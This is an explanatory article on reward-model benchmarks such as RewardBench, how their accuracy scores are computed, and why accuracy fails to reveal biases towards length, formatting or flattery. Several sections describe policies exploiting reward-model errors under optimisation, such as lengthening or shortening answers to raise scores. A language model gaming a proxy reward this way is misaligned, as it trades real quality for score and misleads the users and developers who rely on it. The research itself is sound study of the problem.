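# Reward-model benchmarks and what their accuracy scores reveal about bias

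## Reward models, preference pairs and the accuracy score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in place of human judgement when training language models, because training requires a rating for every answer the language model tries, far more than a team of people could read. Since 2024, beginning with RewardBench, researchers have published benchmarks that test reward models. Such a benchmark consists of prompts with better and worse answers, and the accuracy score is the share of prompts on which the better answer gets the higher reward. Whether a high score rules out a bias towards long, heavily formatted or flattering answers depends on how reward models arrive at their rewards and on what exactly the score measures.

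### Training on preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). The labeller may be a person, a tally of votes on a website or another language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Every two answers in a ranking form a pair, so one prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

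The reward model itself starts out as a language model. The researchers removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and trained the rest to put out one number instead. To fit that number to the pairs, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

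$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training then adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

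Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the chosen answer 1.8 and the rejected answer 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, and the loss is $-\log 0.77 \approx 0.26$. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.46, and the next training step would change them much more. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69.

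The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.8 means little on its own, and nothing in the training makes it comparable with a score of 1.8 on another prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. OpenAI's researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores until the answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

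The labels are noisy. OpenAI's contract labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on their rankings predicted the same labellers' preferences 72.4% of the time and other labellers' preferences 69.6% of the time.

### From scores to a trained model

The best-known use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally let the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The language model in that last step goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$. Its training goal is to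 maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for maximizing this objective. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. He describes RLHF's contribution as largely one of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

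Best-of-N is simpler and does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Developers also select training data this way, using a reward model to rank a model's answers and then training further on the best ones.

Both uses optimise against the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from a result that Leo Gao and colleagues published in 2023. They found that as the policy moves away from its starting point, true quality first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or falls with further optimisation against the proxy. Gao's group could measure "true" quality because they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Aouad and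 his co-authors kept that arrangement, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. They conclude that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. On that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Once a policy reaches the ceiling, further optimisation can only exploit the reward model's errors.

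### Classifiers, implicit rewards and prompted judges

The standard reward model is the network described above, which outputs a single number. Benchmark tables usually list this type as a classifier. Benchmarks also test two other kinds of model that can rank answers.

One comes out of direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and his colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy straight on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The derivation starts from the RLHF goal above, whose best possible policy has a known form, and solves for the reward:

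$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, so computing it is impractical. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it cancels when one takes the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining part of each reward is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability after training and its probability before. If training raises the log-probability of answer A from −43 to −40 and lowers that of answer B from −35 to −36, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.1. Answer A gets the higher reward, even though the trained model is still far more likely to write answer B. The calculation requires the reference model as well as the trained one, and Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced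 RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, tested DPO models only where the reference model was available.

The remaining kind is an ordinary language model prompted to judge answers, often called LLM-as-a-judge or a generative reward model. The wording of the prompt matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts on each such model, one to pick the best of four answers and one to rate each answer separately, and reported whichever worked better. A judge that only picks a winner gives no number for a single answer, so nobody can measure how much its reward for that answer changes after an edit.

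### What accuracy counts

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one or ones. For $n$ items, each with a prompt $x_i$, a chosen answer $y_i^{c}$ and one or more rejected answers $y_{i,j}^{r}$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\, r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > \max_j\, r(x_i, y_{i,j}^{r}) \Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A reward model that handed out random numbers would reach 50% on items with two answers and 25% on items with one chosen and three rejected answers. The two formats are therefore hard to compare directly. A reward model that wins 90% of its single comparisons would win three independent ones in a row only 73% of the time. Real comparisons on one item share the same chosen answer, which should bring the figure somewhat above that.

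When labels record human preferences, disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. Lambert and colleagues report a known ceiling of 60 to 70% for older preference test sets. They built most of RewardBench from answers with a checkable difference, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so that a good reward model could in principle get every item right.

Accuracy also depends on both the reward model and the answers it scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the probability that the reward model and the true reward rank two answers in the same order, when the answers are drawn from a stated distribution. During RLHF, the reward model scores only answers written by the current policy. If those answers differ much from the ones in a benchmark, the benchmark's accuracy score may mislead.

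Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives the chosen answer 1.8 and the rejected answer 0.6 earns the same credit as one that gives them 0.601 and 0.600. The margin doesn't matter in best-of-N either, because the highest-scoring answer is always selected. In reinforcement learning, however, the sizes of the differences determine how strongly each answer affects the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that if a reward model barely separates the answers its policy is likely to give, training is very slow, however accurate the ranking. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the bound ten times longer. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a quite inaccurate one. Their proof of that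 comparison relies on a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with it.

### Attributes, and the early case of length

An attribute is any describable property of an answer, such as its length, its use of Markdown headings and lists, its sentiment, or its agreement with the user. Many attributes have some legitimate connection with quality. For example, Lambert's textbook compares a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a long one that has headings and numbered steps, and presents the richer format as something people now expect. Here, a reward model has a bias if changing one attribute, while keeping the rest of the answer the same, changes the reward on average without a corresponding change in quality.

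Developers worry about bias in reward models because a policy learns whatever raises its score. The training algorithm receives the score without the reasons for it. If bullet points slightly raise the reward on every prompt, the policy can reliably increase its score by adding them, even when it cannot produce a better argument or a correct fact.

Length was the first attribute that researchers examined thoroughly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, a small model by later standards, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write both the good and the bad answers.

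| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
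| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward barely rose within bins, so almost all of the overall gain came from writing longer answers. More of the gain remained on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already near the length limit when training began. The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policy won about as many comparisons as the one trained with the learned reward model.

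That last result is less damning than it looks. Language models simulating human raters judged the comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves. Length alone also doesn't explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer on average than the length-trained policy's. The authors suspect that the KL penalty led the policy to write more descriptive text instead of padding.

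The table's accuracy figures are the most relevant to benchmarks. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer scored within six points of the trained reward model, even though this rule ignores what the answers say. Singhal's group tried to weaken the link between reward and length by adding training pairs in which an answer to the right prompt, even a rejected one, was preferred to a good answer to a different prompt. In the new WebGPT reward model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, but accuracy rose only one point, to 62.5%. Even the correlation is only a rough guide to bias, because a longer answer may also be more informative.

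## Why accuracy does not measure the effect of an attribute

A correlation between reward and length, like the one Singhal and colleagues reported, cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of other attributes that tend to accompany it. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients who take a drug differ from those who do not. Their definitions of a treatment's effect also apply to reward models, and with them we can state exactly what an accuracy score does not measure.

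### The average treatment effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute on a reward model as an average treatment effect (ATE):

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

Here $X$ is a prompt and $R$ is the reward model, written $r$ in the earlier formulas. $Y(1)$ is an answer with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ is an otherwise identical answer without it. Statisticians call the two versions potential outcomes. Usually only one exists. For example, a dataset may contain an answer with headings, but nobody has written the same answer without them.

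Suppose someone wrote the missing versions for three answers. The reward model gives the answers rewards of 1.4, 0.2 and 2.0 with headings, and 1.1, 0.3 and 1.6 without. The differences are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, so the average effect of headings is 0.2.

Reward models are in one respect easier to study than patients, because a reward model can score the same answer with and without an attribute. A patient who has taken a drug cannot also be observed without it. But the second version of the answer is hard to write, and Reber and colleagues use a language model to write it, which introduces errors.

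An average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. If headings raise the reward by 1 on half the prompts and lower it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though headings change the reward on every prompt. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) makes the general point for experiments that the same average effect is compatible with different individual effects, which may call for different decisions.

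### The naive difference in means

An easier calculation requires no rewriting. One sorts the answers in a dataset into $n_1$ answers with the attribute ($W=1$) and $n_0$ without it ($W=0$), and subtracts one mean reward from the other:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} R(x_i,y_i).$$

Suppose a reward model gives 2 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, whatever the formatting. In a sample of 100 answers, 40 of the 50 with headings are correct, as are 20 of the 50 without. The mean rewards are 1.6 and 0.8, so the naive estimate of the effect of headings is 0.8. The true effect is zero, because adding or deleting headings never changes a reward. The naive estimate is confounded by correctness, which raises the reward and is more common among the answers with headings.

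A little algebra shows where the error comes from. With the prompt left out for brevity, the naive estimate converges to

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0)) \mid W=1]}_{\text{effect among answers with the attribute}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(Y(0)) \mid W=0]}_{\text{confounding}}.$$

The confounding term is the gap that would remain between the two groups if every answer lost the attribute. In the example, it accounts for all of the 0.8. Collecting more answers of the same kind does not shrink it.

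Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem using DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, in place of a reward model. Its output should depend on whether a film review is positive and hardly at all on the review's length. They drew several samples of 9,374 reviews each, strengthening the correlation between length and positivity from one sample to the next. The naive estimate of the length effect changed strongly with the sample, although the classifier stayed the same.

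The confounding can be large in practice. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a network called a critic scored 16,384 answers. The mean score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of the answers to 0.13 for those at the length limit, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.92 to 0.14. Much of the fall in score therefore reflected the fall in correctness, although the scores alone would suggest a severe bias against long answers. The paper uses the word "bias" only for the part of the trend that correctness does not explain.

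Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who receives the treatment, which balances all other factors on average (*Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, 2025). Without random assignment, analysts compare cases that match on the confounding factors. In the headings example, correct answers average 2 with or without headings, and incorrect ones average 0 either way, so the comparison correctly shows that headings have no effect. This works only with a sufficient list of confounding factors, which the paper assumes the user will supply. Correctness is easy to list for a mathematical answer, but the list for an answer to an open question would have to include tone, level of detail, grammar, choice of examples and much else.

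### One hundred preference pairs

Accuracy can be confounded in the same way. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the winning answers in a dataset are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. For example, the chosen answer in a benchmark of 100 pairs might be longer in 80 and shorter in 20.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of answers, and the better answer is longer in 80 pairs and shorter in 20. Model A always gives the longer answer the higher reward, so it ranks the 80 pairs correctly and the 20 incorrectly. Length doesn't affect model B's rewards, and it ranks 80% of each group correctly (64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20). Both models score 80%, so their accuracy doesn't show whether length affects their rewards.

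Stratified accuracy, which is accuracy computed separately for each group of pairs, distinguishes models A and B. Model A scores 100% where the chosen answer is longer and 0% where it is shorter, while model B scores 80% in both groups. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its two scores, weighted by each group's share of the benchmark's pairs. With 50 pairs of each kind, model A's overall accuracy would drop to 50%, while model B's would stay at 80%.

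The reward of another model, C, depends only on the amount of Markdown, and in these 100 pairs the longer answer always has more Markdown.

| | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Effect of length | Effect of Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% | 0% | positive | zero |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | zero | zero |
| Model C | 80% | 100% | 0% | zero | positive |

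Lengthening an answer with plain prose does not change model C's reward, so its length effect is zero. Its stratified accuracy is still the same as model A's, because the two models rank every pair the same way. Regrouping the pairs therefore cannot distinguish the models. That requires different answers, in which length changes and Markdown does not.

Accuracy on a real test set can fail to show which attribute a reward model responds to. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. A reward model that fails on these pairs may be responding to length, to Markdown or to both. Separately scoring the pairs with equal amounts of Markdown could help distinguish these explanations.

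The same ambiguity arises in training. Liu and colleagues model the probability of a label as depending on $\beta_s S + \beta_a A$, where $S$ is how much better one answer meets the prompt and $A$ is an artifact such as extra length. If $A$ equals $S$ in every pair, weights of 2 on quality and 0 on length predict the same labels as weights of 1 and 1. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether length influenced the labellers, and a reward model fitted to those data may learn either set of weights. Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but they needed only one case to prove that the two explanations cannot always be distinguished.

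*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports accuracies stratified by length for three reward models on RewardBench, after setting aside 500 items for tuning. The overall accuracy also includes pairs of equal length, which belong to neither length group.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
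|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 7 billion | 86.68% | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| GRM | 2 billion | 88.96% | 89.94% | 89.34% |
| INF | 70 billion | 96.60% | 96.72% | 95.70% |

The overall scores of FsfairX and GRM are about two points apart, but the gap between the groups is 17 points for FsfairX and less than one point for GRM. Models A and B differ in roughly the same way, and an overall score does not show this difference.

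The gap still does not measure the length effect. The pairs with a shorter chosen answer may be harder, in which case a reward model that ignores length would also do worse on them. A small gap does not rule out a bias either. On RM-Bench, which presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate styles, GRM scored 86.68% when the better answer had the more elaborate style and 45.68% when the worse answer had it. RewardBench's length groups had shown no such difference.

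Groups can also become very small. Shinoda and colleagues also grouped the pairs by bold text. Where the chosen answer had less bold text, all three reward models scored either 66.67% or 100%, which is consistent with a group of only three pairs.

### An effect too small to change the ranking

Even with perfectly chosen pairs, accuracy does not register the size of an effect. Consider a reward of the form

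$$r = \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}.$$

The attribute effect of length, $b$, is the change in reward when an answer gets one unit longer and its quality stays the same. Suppose that in every test pair the chosen answer is one unit shorter, and its better quality gives it a reward advantage of 2. Its total advantage is then $2-b$. Accuracy is 100% whether $b$ is 0 or 1.9, but the total advantage shrinks from 2 to 0.1, and the probability that a labeller prefers the better answer, as predicted by the Bradley-Terry model, falls from 88% to 52%. At $b=2$ the answers tie, and above that accuracy is zero.

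Real pairs differ in their quality gaps, so accuracy declines in steps as $b$ increases. The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the quality gap exceeds $b$ times the number of units by which the rejected answer is longer. With four pairs whose quality gaps are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and a rejected answer one unit longer in each, accuracy is 100% for $b=0.4$, 75% for $b=0.9$, 50% for $b=1.5$ and 25% for $b=3$. Benchmarks whose answers differ clearly in quality are therefore the least sensitive to bias. When the chosen answer is longer, a positive $b$ raises its score relative to the rejected answer and cannot lower accuracy.

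### Why a small effect matters under optimisation

A policy may produce many answers of nearly equal quality during training, and even a small $b$ determines how these rank. When best-of-N selection chooses among equally good answers, it picks the longest for any positive $b$.

In reinforcement learning, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two versions of an answer have equal quality but one is a unit longer, a reward bonus of $b$ per unit of length multiplies the odds of the longer version by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, the factor is about 7.4. If the starting model wrote the longer version one time in ten and the shorter one otherwise, the optimised policy writes the longer version about 45% of the time. Yet on a benchmark pair with a quality gap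 of 2, the same bonus would not make the reward model lose the point unless the rejected answer was at least ten units longer.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this ideal policy to trace how a systematic shift in the labels can pass through the reward model and change the odds of different answers. In practice, according to the paper, the change depends on the model's capacity, the optimisation procedure and how the rewards vary across answers.

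When *Unlocking the Critic* used the critic's raw score as the reward in training, the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The reward started 0.19 above the true share of correct answers and ended 0.70 above it. Accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230. The bias favoured short answers, whereas reward models are usually criticised for favouring long ones. In a comparison of increasingly strong corrections for length, answers became 35.2% shorter without correction, 4.2% shorter and 12.8% longer at intermediate strengths, and 33.6% longer with full correction. Answers became shorter or longer depending on which the reward still favoured after correction.

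Changing the optimisation method does not prevent a flawed scorer from being exploited. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that training, selection and automatic prompt-writing can all exploit a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training can make answers wordier, selection can keep the wordiest candidates, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate. These methods don't need any representation of the scorer's defect, only the ability to produce wordy answers and favour them.

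### Labels, pairs and the reward model itself

An attribute can become tied to high scores in three places, and accuracy treats each of them differently.

Labellers may favour the attribute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, reports that human raters systematically reward long answers and sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user. If similar raters labelled the test data, reproducing this bias raises a reward model's accuracy. The paper also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

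The way developers build the pairs can link an attribute to the labels even when every label is right. If a stronger language model writes most of the chosen answers and also uses more headings, headings predict the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such patterns. They had a language model propose simple checks, such as whether an answer exceeds a certain length, and kept the checks that predicted the labels in two separate portions of the data.

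Such patterns appeared in five of the benchmark's six parts. In the Focus part, the dominant patterns linked length and formatting to the rejected answers. In the factuality part, Markdown headers predicted the label, and in the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted it without error. The safety pattern may be entirely proper, since a refusal can be the right answer to a dangerous request. In the sixth part, on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

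Any reward model could use patterns like these as shortcuts, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether one does on RewardBench 2. They did test two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They edited selected patterns out of the sentences without changing how the sentences were related in meaning, and recorded how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by about ten. A strong shortcut in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it. The edits also have limits, because removing one pattern can change other properties of the text.

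Balancing the training data does not isolate the effect of length either. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training sets so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On the dialogue data of RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. The remaining correlation on RLCD could reflect a bias in the reward model or a real tendency of longer answers to be better. Distinguishing between these explanations again requires two versions of the same answer.

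### The case for accuracy

Developers have good reason to check whether a reward model ranks the better answer first. Razin and colleagues criticize accuracy but still call it a natural yardstick, because it indicates how likely a higher reward is to mean higher true quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, argues that the ultimate test of a reward model is the policy trained with it. Training a policy for every candidate costs too much, so the benchmark uses cheaper measures and checks them against the results of training.

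*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found, in a synthetic setting, a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Part of the reason may be that ranking errors differ in their consequences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that too low a reward for a mediocre answer can speed up training, because it steers the policy away from such answers. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These predict policy performance better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak.

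An attribute effect would be a poor replacement for accuracy. A reward model that returned random numbers would be free of bias but useless, because length, Markdown, flattery and correctness would all have an average effect of zero on its scores. A large effect may also be what developers want, as with correctness.

Length is a harder case because relevant detail perhaps should raise the reward, but padding should not. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, and notes that some users explicitly ask for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length also lowered accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

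Whether an effect counts as a bias therefore depends on a separate judgement about quality. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to the behaviour of a language model trained with it.

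## RewardBench and its pairs from many sources

RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Lambert and colleagues released it in March 2024 with a public leaderboard and tested more than 80 models, from 400 million to 70 billion parameters. It measures accuracy on preference pairs, a format that many later benchmarks kept.

Lambert's group took most of the pairs from existing evaluation sets and checked them by hand. In many pairs, the two answers come from different sources, such as a strong and a weak language model, or a person and a language model. These answers differ in quality, as intended, but they can also differ in length, tone and formatting.

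### Four sections and one score

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Strong models, or answers with high ratings | Weak models, or answers with low ratings |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers that follow the instruction | Often answers to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals and harmless answers (490 pairs), helpful answers (250 pairs) | Harmful answers, needless refusals |
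| Reasoning | 1,431 | Human solutions to mathematics problems (447 pairs), correct code (984 pairs) | Faulty solutions by a language model, code with a bug |

A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains about 17,000 pairs from four older preference datasets. It counts half as much as each of the others because the labels are noisy and the tasks loosely defined. The final score is a weighted average of the section scores:

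$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

ArmoRM, the top reward model in the 2024 paper, had an overall score of 89.0, with 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, 92.2% on Safety, 97.3% on Reasoning and 74.3% on Prior Sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro came second with 88.1, but that score averages only the first four categories because it had no result on Prior Sets. ArmoRM averaged 90.8 on those four.

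Individual pairs differ considerably in how much they affect the final score. Mathematics and code each make up half of the Reasoning score, although code has more than twice as many pairs. One Chat pair moves the final score about as much as five or six code pairs do. Chat has 12% of the pairs in the four core sections but 22% of the weight in the final score, so an attribute that tends to distinguish strong chat models from weak ones can affect that score more than the number of Chat pairs would suggest.

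Prior Sets gives each of its four datasets equal weight, whether the dataset contains 221 pairs or 9,000. Some reward models, such as UltraRM, were trained on the training portions of these datasets, so their scores there may partly reflect that training.

### Strong and weak chat models

Most Chat pairs come from AlpacaEval, an evaluation in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with those of a reference model. Lambert's group picked pairs of chatbots with very different win rates and used the better chatbot's answers as the chosen ones. They built three subsets this way, called Easy, Length and Hard. The table gives the chatbots' win rates and the accuracy of three reward models on each subset.

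| | Easy (100 pairs) | Length (95 pairs) | Hard (95 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the chosen answers | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Tülu 2 DPO 70B |
| Writer of the rejected answers | Alpaca 7B | Guanaco 13B | Davinci003 |
| Win rates of the two writers | 97.7%, 26.5% | 92.7%, 52.6% | 95.0%, 50.0% |
| Accuracy of FsfairX | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 99.0% | 41.1% | 96.8% |
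| Accuracy of Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 8.0% | 71.6% | 35.8% |

For the Length subset, the researchers chose two chatbots whose answers were about equally long on average, 1,790 characters for Llama 2 Chat and 1,774 for Guanaco. The answers in a single pair can still differ in length.

OpenAssistant's reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, ranks nearly every pair correctly on Easy and Hard but does no better than guessing on Length. Difficulty does not readily explain the drop, because the win rates of the two models that wrote the answers differ by about as much on Length (40 percentage points) as on Hard (45 points). A reward model that relies on length would be expected to show this pattern, but the scores do not prove that this one does, because a different pair of models wrote the answers in each subset. A reward model that penalised some other feature of Llama 2 Chat's answers,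 such as their tone, could get the same three scores. Win rates are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the language model that judged AlpacaEval may have favoured long answers.

Qwen1.5-4B-Chat shows the reverse pattern. It prefers the answers of Alpaca 7B, the weakest answering model in the table, to those of GPT-4 Turbo in 92 of 100 cases, yet it does fairly well when average lengths match. A preference for short answers would explain this if GPT-4 Turbo's answers are usually longer. But Qwen's rewards are implicit in its DPO training and depend on a reference model, and its developers did not clearly document which one they used. When Lambert's group left the reference model out of the calculation for the larger Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, its Chat score rose by 31 points and its Chat Hard score fell by 29. The odd scores may therefore reflect how the researchers computed the reward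 as much as what the model learned.

FsfairX is almost perfect on all three subsets. More than ten models exceeded 90% on the Length subset, so many reward models could evidently recognise the better chat answer without help from average length. They may still favour longer answers, since a large quality gap can outweigh a bonus for length.

The remaining 68 Chat pairs come from MT Bench, for which GPT-4 rated answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The easier pairs match an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, and the others match an answer rated 9 with one rated 2 to 5. Answers with very low ratings were often gibberish or repetitive text, which many reward models spot easily. The researchers removed about a tenth of the MT Bench pairs they checked, some for factual errors.

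Lambert's group says it designed RewardBench so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. This is true at most on average, since Shinoda and colleagues could still separate out a group of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. The RewardBench paper charts average answer lengths for each subset, and Lambert's group acknowledges that understanding length bias requires more detailed statistical tests.

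### Mathematics by people and by machines

In each of the 447 mathematics pairs, the chosen answer is a human-written reference solution from MATH, a dataset of difficult problems, and the rejected answer is an incorrect solution by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. Kim and colleagues examined such pairs in 2024, when they introduced their own benchmark, RewardMATH. According to *AceMath* (2024), they found that human solutions are typically shorter than machine-written ones and contain fewer details.

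A reward model can therefore score well on these pairs by favouring terse solutions, without checking any mathematics. One that favours long solutions will tend to score badly even if it can recognise errors. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model may be an example. It scored only 34.0% on Reasoning, and if it guessed on the code pairs, it ranked about 18% of the mathematics pairs correctly. Its Reasoning and Chat results fit a preference for long answers, but they also fit a preference for text by certain language models.

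RewardMATH removes the contrast between human and machine writing. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, and language models wrote the incorrect ones, using 14 open and proprietary models according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). For each problem, the reward model has to score the one correct solution above nine incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Most reward models reached only about 30% or less, according to *AceMath*, while accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs had passed 95%.

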